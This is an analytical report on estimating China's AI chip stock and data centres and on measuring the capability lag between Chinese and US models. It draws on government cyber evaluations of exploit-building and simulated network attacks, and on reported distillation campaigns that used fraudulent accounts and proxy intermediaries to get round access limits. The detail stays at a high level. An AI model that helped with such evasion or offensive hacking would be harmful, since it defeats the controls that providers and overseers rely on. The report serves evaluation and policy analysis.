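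Two other figures allow a rough check. Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, published in ChinaTalk, estimates how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their customers. His total was also 2.8 million. He and Zakaria compared results only after both had finished, but Corvino admits that his method involved a lot of guessing, so the close match is partly luck. Separately, a Chinese official said in a speech that China's AI computing power was 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second. That equals 1.6 million H100s if he was counting 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if he was counting 8-bit ones, which a chip performs about twice as fast. Zakaria's count without the rented chips is 1.8 million.

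### The dispute over Huawei

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of Zakaria's total for Chinese-made chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000.

They may have been counting different things. Kessler was talking about production capacity, and many of the Ascend chips of 2025 used parts that did not come from Chinese factories. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip that year, found processors made by TSMC and memory made by South Korean firms. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. An official could therefore be roughly right about China's factories and still badly underestimate how many chips Huawei would deliver.

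Private analysts' estimates also vary widely depending on which part they treat as scarce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* looked at processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. It estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced production lines for them. But the best AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, made of memory dies stacked beside the processor, and China makes little of it. Counting processor dies alone would repeat the mistake of the 1940s analysts who tracked uranium ore when refining and reactors were the limiting steps.

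Epoch AI therefore counted memory. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026:

- 750,000 with a slower and more plentiful kind of memory
- 430,000 older chips, using stockpiled foreign memory and some smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 with newly smuggled memory

The total of 880,000 H100-equivalents matches a press report of Huawei's own plans. It is less than 4 per cent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its share could stay around 1 per cent until 2028.

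*China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), is more pessimistic about Huawei. It argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. That does not fit Epoch AI's numbers. A hundredfold increase on 880,000 is 88 million, nearly four times the 23 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. CFR must have started from a far lower figure for Huawei or measured output in another way. Both sources put Nvidia far ahead, but they imply quite different estimates of how many chips China can make without imports.

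Even analysts who agree on the number of chips may disagree about how powerful each one is. Tom's Hardware rates one version of Huawei's new Ascend 950 between an H100 and an H200. Epoch AI finds that the 950 does only about half as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100.

### From chips to a training run

To work out how much training a group of chips could do, an analyst multiplies four numbers:

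training compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

The share of peak speed is always well below one, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose that a laboratory runs 50,000 chips for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers, and achieves 35 per cent of that. The training compute is then

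50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that the Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. To estimate the computation used, an outsider would also need to know which kind of chip it was. By ChinaTalk's conversion, an Ascend 910C is worth about 0.77 of an H100 and the older 910B about 0.34. Running 50,000 chips for ninety days at the same 35 per cent utilisation would give about 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations with the 910C and 4.6 × 10²⁵ with the 910B.

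### How the errors combine

The analyst may be wrong about every number in the formula. Suppose his chip count could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, and his figure for the share of peak speed by a factor of 1.5. To predict the model's capability, he must also judge how efficiently the laboratory's methods use each operation, and that estimate could be off by another factor of 3. Analysts use the term "effective compute" for training compute adjusted for the quality of methods.

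If all three errors pointed the same way, he would be wrong by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 3, or 13.5. Independent errors usually cancel to some extent. To combine them, he squares their logarithms, adds the squares and takes the square root:

√((ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 1.6, and e¹·⁶ ≈ 5.

The overall uncertainty is therefore a factor of about 5 in either direction. Knowing the share of peak speed exactly would only reduce that factor to 4.7, so the analyst should spend his time on the chips and the methods.

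The time a factor of 5 represents depends on how fast the field is growing. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a factor of 5 takes 21 months. But the rate covers only hardware, and methods improve too. If better methods also made each operation four times as productive every year, effective compute would grow tenfold a year and a factor of 5 would take about eight months. An analyst who estimated from chips alone that China was eight months behind could not then rule out that it was level, or sixteen months behind.

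The errors may not be independent either. Someone with a low opinion of a rival's engineers, as many Americans had of Soviet engineers in the 1940s, may underestimate the rival's chips, its skill in using them and its methods. The combined estimate could then be too low by the full factor of 13.5, equivalent to nearly 14 months of growth even at a tenfold annual rate.

People can also exaggerate the uncertainty. The ends of ChinaTalk's range, 1.8 and 4.8 million, are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures in its table. The true total could reach either end only if all four estimates were far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is closer to 2.2 to 4.0 million.

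### What satellites show

Large numbers of chips need buildings, electricity and cooling, all of which a satellite can photograph. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study, describes what to look for. The main halls are very large, with flat and usually pale roofs. They sit among electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and chillers or cooling towers with big round fans. A similar building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

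Cooling equipment is the most useful of these clues, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the site must remove. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates how much power a whole site can use from measurements of its chillers and cooling towers. Dividing that figure by about 1.3 gives the power available to the computers, and dividing again by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. The results are rough. For Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, the method gave between 200 and 500 megawatts (MW), while the published figure was 300 MW.

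Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a site in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. The analysts could tell that the first building was in use by June 2025 because the fans on some of its cooling towers had left coloured smears in the image, as moving objects do when a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026 water vapour was visible above that building's towers but not above a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were also turning and cars were parked outside, so the analysts counted it as working. In August they estimated the whole site at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

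The last step, from power to chips, depends on which chips are inside the building. The analysts concluded, partly from the companies' disclosures, that Horinger uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis and the world's largest known AI data centre, has 1,246 MW and nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is two and a half times Horinger's computing power per megawatt, so an estimate based on a site's electrical power alone could be wrong by about that factor.

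Satellite images are especially good at exposing exaggeration. On 21 April 2025 the developer of a large data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. A satellite image taken 18 days earlier shows that builders had not finished the foundations. The steel appears to have neared completion only in August. Analysts can catch such a false claim without access to the site, which they could not do for Khrushchev's missile factories before reconnaissance satellites.

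Public coverage of Chinese data centres is still limited. Besides Horinger, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, with 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents. In a 2026 note, Federal Reserve staff treat such data on Chinese clusters as a minimum. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because so little information was available. Even in the United States, Epoch AI's researchers say they miss many data centres below 100 MW, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

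A Chinese analyst counting American chips has an easier job. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and they report their spending to investors. Anyone can look up the power and location of their largest sites. But he has the same difficulty working out how a data centre is used. Epoch AI's researchers say that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. The same hall could train a new model for one company in the morning and serve another company's customers in the afternoon.

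### The chance of finding a secret site

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed what is known about detecting undeclared data centres. They conclude that analysts can find most sites above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, if the owner is not trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. The threshold rests on a single open study, in which a computer program searched satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

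A site with 10,000 H100s would need about 15 months to do the 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in the example above. A state that wanted a secret frontier model within a few months would need a much larger site or several smaller ones working together. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they cannot rule it out. As with Soviet missile launchers, a careful search that finds nothing is therefore fairly strong evidence against one enormous secret site but very weak evidence against a small one.

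Electricity records could help find hidden data centres, since a data centre draws a large, steady supply day and night. But a rival's power companies are unlikely to share them, and a 10 MW load is not conclusive. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size, most of them unrelated to frontier AI, and smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking suppliers, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips.

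The alternative is to follow the chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be more reliable than hunting for buildings, because few firms make the chips and because new training techniques let many separate data centres act as one. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing could leave around a million unaccounted for. This would limit the size of any hidden cluster, but the limit would be very high.

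Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips if the United States and China agreed to look for them together. If they missed 1.5 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 300,000 would remain hidden, six times the number of chips in the worked example. An intelligence agency watching a rival without any agreement would presumably find a smaller share.

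### What a chip count cannot measure

Even a perfect count would measure a country's computing power, which is only part of what determines how good its models are. The connections between chips also matter, because thousands of chips exchange data constantly during a training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's links are more than ten times as fast as the standard ones used with the Ascend 910C. Huawei has developed a faster link, but it has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, and its software is less mature. Huawei chips counted as equivalent to one H100 will therefore usually do less training than an actual H100.

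Better training methods can make a chip count understate a rival's progress. A laboratory that learns to train an equally good model with a third of the operations gains as much as if it had tripled its chips, and neither customs records nor satellite images would show the gain. Distilling a competitor's model can have a similar effect. A chip count therefore becomes a worse guide over time. An analyst in 2026 who still used a 2024 estimate of how many chips a given level of ability requires would probably place the rival too far behind.

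Radioactive dust showed American analysts within weeks of the Soviet bomb test that their estimates were wrong, but AI training leaves no comparable evidence. A data centre uses about as much power and gives off about as much heat when training a failed model as when training the best in the world. Analysts who have misjudged a rival's chips or methods may not find out until the laboratory releases a model or somebody leaks information.

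## Testing the rival's released models and tracing what they borrowed

Once a Chinese laboratory has published a model's parameters, an American analyst can test the model directly instead of inferring its ability from chips and electricity. Cold War analysts seldom had evidence like this. American engineers took apart a MiG-25 fighter after a Soviet pilot defected to Japan in it in 1976, but they had no similar chance to examine a Soviet ICBM.

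The US government gives this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how its staff downloaded the parameters from Hugging Face and ran the model on cloud servers they controlled. They then reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly.

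Small choices in the set-up still affect scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI added a short instruction that Z.ai recommends, which tells the model to explain its answer, state it exactly and say how confident it is. Without that instruction, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower, so an examiner who hadn't read Z.ai's advice would have underrated the model.

### The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) across five fields. CAISI committed to the overall set in advance, so it could not pick tests after seeing the results. It kept one benchmark, PortBench, unpublished. In PortBench a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used were also non-public, though a few outsiders may have seen them.

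| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
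| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined ability score | All five | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

To combine the scores, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

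probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Because the computer also estimates the difficulties, models that took different tests can go on one scale. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models for its chart of American and Chinese progress.

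On the published scale, every 200 points triple the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, or 2.3 steps of 200, and 3²·³ is about 12.5. Suppose V4 solves a certain task half the time, so that its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 12.5 to 1, and it solves the task about 93 per cent of the time. (CAISI also gives the scale as tenfold odds per 400 points. That makes the ratio about 14, and the answer is still 93 per cent.)

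The 460-point gap corresponds to very different gaps in success rate on easy and hard tasks. If V4 solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it nearly six times in ten. If V4 solves it nine times in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 99 times in a hundred, only nine percentage points more. Tests that are easy for both models therefore hide most of the gap, as the mathematics rows suggest.

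CAISI expressed the gap in months by looking for an American model of similar ability. It found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the American frontier had gained about 460 points in eight months, or 57 a month. At that rate, V4's statistical error of 28 points equals about half a month, whereas CAISI's and DeepSeek's choices of tests led to estimates six months apart.

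DeepSeek's claim had some basis. In CAISI's table, V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and came within a point on another. But it is 199 points behind overall, partly because CAISI gives each field the same weight. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so the two results where V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by the largest proportion made up two-fifths of the total, while three good mathematics results shared one-fifth. Equal weights are defensible, but someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics would have measured a much shorter lag.

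CAISI tested the April preview of V4, so nobody should apply the eight months to the stronger official version without a new test.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which surprised Silicon Valley, on 16 July and promised to publish the model's parameters by 27 July. On general tests, it was close to the leading American models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, gives it 158 points on Epoch AI's broad index, against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

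CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested K3's ability to hack and published the results on 23 July, before the model's parameters were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests. In one, ExploitBench, the model gets a flawed version of the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Across 41 such tasks, K3 scored 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 24.4, while the most capable American models, which the two institutes did not name, averaged 76.2. The American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 tasks, and K3 on none.

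The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. The network had no defenders or alarms, so these models might not do as well against a real company.

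The institutes called the results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. They had also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do. That is the right way to compare the maximum capabilities of the two countries' models, but it exaggerates the difference in what a hacker with a subscription could get from them.

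Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, treated the result as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which AISI had just published, gave grounds for more anxiety. It found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

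Both readings fit the numbers, because the best American models had just improved sharply. Earlier that July CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 57.2 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2's score differed by three points between the two publications, so the results aren't strictly comparable. But K3 was evidently far below the newest models and not far below Opus 4.8, which was already on public sale. Private testers also found K3 a real advance. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 solved long attack problems in a set where GLM-5.2 had solved none, though it had no confirmed successes on the hardest set.

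The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered another explanation for why K3 was nearly level on general tests but well behind on ExploitBench. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about hacking, so a company that copied Claude's answers would collect plenty about programming and very little about attacks.

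The explanation is plausible but unproven, since Moonshot may not have trained K3 much on hacking. Another Chinese company soon overcame whatever had limited K3.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the parameters for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, the company describes these abilities as "emergent", a by-product of training for programming. If that is correct, a laboratory can build a model that is good at hacking without training it on another model's answers about hacking.

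Sources disagree about how far GLM-5.3 had caught up when it appeared in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), compared it with Mythos Preview, which had appeared in April, because GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. The House Homeland Security Committee cites this finding in its November 2026 report and concludes that nobody should still assume a safe six-month American lead in hacking. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's analyst Barry, put GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview was public.

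There is reason to check Anthropic's finding, because the company competes with Z.ai and had given Mythos Preview only to selected users, and a dangerous Chinese equivalent without proper safeguards supports its case for caution. CAISI tested GLM-5.3 separately and found it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, Fasano and colleagues report. Anthropic's finding may differ from Epoch AI's figure mostly because Anthropic concentrated on building attacks from start to finish, while Epoch AI's index averages many hacking tests. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had seen from an open model but still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

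Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed on 23 October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the general index of Artificial Analysis, the testing company that had ranked K3 third in July. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives its score as 46 to 47 and puts it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. The gap grew in November, when Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65. On this index, China was slightly ahead of OpenAI for a few weeks but well behind Anthropic. A national lag compares only the best model on each side, so here it should be measured against Anthropic's.

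### Why measured lags disagree

The published lags for Chinese models released in 2026 run from two months to eight.

| Chinese model | Who measured, and what | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek, tests of its own choice | About 2 months |
| V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | About 8 months |
| V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | About 4 months |
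| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index, model releases | 93 days |

The choice of tests explains a good part of this. Even within hacking, AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long attacks. AISI trusted the second figure less, which came from a small set of simulated networks. It also noted that a model may stall on long attacks because it loses track of the plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

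Contamination is another cause. If the answers to a public test have got into a model's training data, the model may repeat them without being able to solve similar problems. A developer can also train towards a well-known test without copying any answers. V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and 16 points behind on the unpublished PortBench. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Contamination would produce gaps like these, but PortBench also requires a different kind of work from SWE-Bench, so the results don't prove that either company cheated.

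The software a model runs in also affects its test results. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent programming test. In that test GLM-5.3 ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whereas CAISI runs all models in one plain framework. Using a tool like Claude Code is closer to what customers do, but a shared framework is better for comparing the models alone.

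Testers also have to limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model may produce on each task. Chinese models often cost much less for the same number of tokens. AISI calculated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times. This would help a hacker, who can tell at once when an attack has worked, more than a scientist who has to check 70 answers by hand. AISI added that its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

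A trend line can hide short-term changes. CAISI fits a straight line to each country's best models and concludes that the United States usually leads by roughly eight months. The gap on Epoch AI's general index, which SCSP read approximately from a chart, varies much more. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and rose to 9 by November 2025. Kimi K3 then reduced it to 5. An average lag is useful for long-term planning, but it would be a poor guide to the gap in the week after a big release.

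The testers have interests as well. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. His department also runs the export controls on chips, so a large American lead makes its policy look successful. Legislators who want stricter rules benefit from a small one. Earlier in 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) put the lead at about three months instead of the often-cited 18, as HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* recounts.

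CAISI's results don't read like propaganda, however its minister interpreted them. In November 2025 it found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, improved only modestly on DeepSeek's work, but also that its release was a sign of growing depth in Chinese AI. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had found the opposite about DeepSeek's earlier models. AISI, which belongs to another government, agreed with CAISI that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on hacking tasks. The weak point is that no outsider can rerun PortBench, which has to stay secret to be useful.

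An official should therefore ask for the lag in the field he cares about. For general ability in the first half of 2026, the best-supported estimate is six to eight months, because it comes from tests that were chosen in advance and partly unseen by developers. American companies also lag one another by a few months. On the Progress Index, Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Claude Fable 5.

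### What a released model leaves out

These tests show only the minimum a laboratory can do. Its real ability may be much greater, because it may have weakened the released model on purpose. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it released the parameters of K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If so, a hacking test of K3.1 Pro measures Moonshot's caution as well as its ability, and the company could presumably train a more dangerous version for itself or for the state.

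Release policies may also bias the sample of models available for testing. EconoTimes describes a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts models into three tiers by comparing them with the strongest open-weight model and the global frontier. A model's tier determines whether its parameters may be published. If the document is genuine, the models most likely to stay private may be those that would shorten the measured lag if outsiders could test them.

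### How distillation works

A test also measures a model's ability regardless of where that ability came from. Part of a Chinese model's score may come from distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. The answers may include the steps of a solution or the commands that the stronger model gave to other software. The developer never obtains the stronger model's parameters. It saves money because someone else has already paid for the trial and error needed to build a model that can give such answers.

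Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Americans object to doing this to a competitor's model by deception. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that in April 2026 the White House accused China of running such campaigns on an industrial scale. SCSP describes "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass a customer's questions to an American model and hide where they came from. These get round limits on who may use the model and from which country. Many of their customers may just want access to a good chatbot, so finding a transfer station does not prove distillation.

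### The evidence

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which disclosed them in February and June 2026. SCSP's study of October collects them. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies:

- Alibaba, more than 28.8 million
- MiniMax, more than 13 million
- Moonshot, more than 3.4 million
- DeepSeek, more than 150,000

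MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of its release. It looks as if the company was collecting training data, though keen customers also switch quickly. The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might need, which helps explain why Anthropic did not stop the campaign sooner.

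SCSP labels the counts as allegations by Anthropic, the company that was copied, and notes that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic saw the traffic, so it is in the best position to count it, but it is less able to tell what happened to the answers afterwards. It also benefits if Washington restricts its Chinese competitors.

Two House committees said in a joint report in November 2026 that much of China's apparent progress depends on American models. According to the Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from these models. According to the same finding, American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, so some of the borrowing may happen with the owners' consent.

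The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) is less independent than it looks as evidence of where the Chinese models' ability came from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the report's main company sources as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the programming tool Cursor. These companies know why they use Chinese models but have no special knowledge of how the models were developed. The committees also consulted American AI developers, probably including some that had made the accusations, and relied on classified briefings that the public cannot check. The report is mainly about the risk of dependence, and its title warns that China wants American companies "addicted" to its models.

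Before these figures appeared, the House Select Committee on the CCP had judged in 2025 that it was "highly likely" DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. Mahmood (2026), testifying for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, told the committee that independent reporting had since corroborated this.

Most Chinese replies have addressed other points. China's commerce ministry answered the charge against Moonshot directly, but Alibaba's denial in SCSP's study concerns a separate allegation about its supply of chips. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese experts called the House inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies. The inquiry may well be politically motivated, but that doesn't affect whether the accounts were fake.

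### How much of the ability is borrowed

Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much distillation helped. Alibaba supposedly collected eight times as many as Moonshot, yet Moonshot had China's strongest model in July. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a third of one per cent of the total, yet its V4 was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested when it came out. Choosing questions well may matter far more than asking many. The figures also leave out exchanges with models other than Claude.

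The timing also weakens the broadest version of the claim. On Epoch AI's index, most of the narrowing took place between September 2023 and January 2025. The Alibaba campaign, which accounted for almost two-thirds of the exchanges Anthropic counted, came more than a year later. Earlier distillation from other American models may have contributed, as the Select Committee believed, but these numbers are not evidence that it did. SCSP itself accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that test scores cannot separate those from the effects of copying.

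The trend lines don't help either, because a follower that copies the leader will stay a roughly constant distance behind, and so will one that does all its own research at the same speed. An analyst would learn more from uneven scores, especially weakness in subjects where the American developer blocks answers. The Decoder made this argument about K3, but GLM-5.3 shows why one such case isn't enough. The rival laboratory could settle the question by training the same model with and without the copied answers, and its engineers may already know the result.

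### If access ended

Progress made by copying another model's answers may stall because the answers go out of date. The bomb designs that Soviet spies supplied would have worked just as well ten years later, but training on the answers of last year's model teaches a new model roughly what last year's model could do. The follower therefore needs access to the next model to keep up.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the American frontier gains 57 points a month on CAISI's scale. A Chinese laboratory gains 40 by its own efforts, and copying closes another 5 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The gap settles where copying exactly makes up the shortfall:

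(57 − 40) / 0.05 = 340 points, or about six months.

At that distance the laboratory gains 57 points a month and looks as fast as its rival. If copying stopped, its models would keep what they had already learned, but the gap would grow by 17 points a month. After a year it would be 544 points, or about nine and a half months. All the Chinese figures here are invented, and if the laboratory made 55 points of progress a month on its own, losing the ability to copy would barely slow it.

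Real laboratories can partly make up for losing access to American models. In programming and mathematics, a computer can check many answers, so a model can improve by trial and error without a teacher model, and may surpass the one it started from. A laboratory can also learn from the published models of other Chinese companies. Washington would struggle to cut off access completely while intermediaries can open thousands of accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

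A slowdown in Chinese progress might be difficult to interpret, because Chinese laboratories could lose chips at the same time as they lost the ability to copy. EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on advanced computing might delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which had been expected that month, until 2027, and lengthen the interval between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. If Anthropic also managed to shut out the copiers that winter, an analyst would not know which of the two had caused the slowdown.

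## DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025: what was known and who was surprised

In January 2025, when the American lead on Epoch AI's general index had shrunk to about three points, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. American technology shares fell sharply. Officials from both the outgoing and incoming administrations said they were surprised, although DeepSeek had been publishing its methods for more than a year.

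DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using machine learning. Allen told a House science subcommittee in April 2025, in *DeepSeek*, that such firms often own their data centres and work hard to make them faster. High-Flyer has probably run its own data centre since 2019, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*. It set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. In 2024 DeepSeek released V2, in which it tried out two ways of saving computing power. One uses only a small part of the model for each piece of text, and the other compresses the data the model stores about text it has already processed.

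V3 followed in late December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described the design in detail and gave scores close to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models. It also disclosed that V3 had learned some of its reasoning from a model in the "DeepSeek-R1 series", which was then available to the public only as a preview.

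DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office. On Sunday 26 January its free app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's app store. American technology shares fell sharply the next day, and the chipmaker Nvidia had the largest single-day loss of market value on record, according to Fortune (2025). Share prices partly recovered that week.

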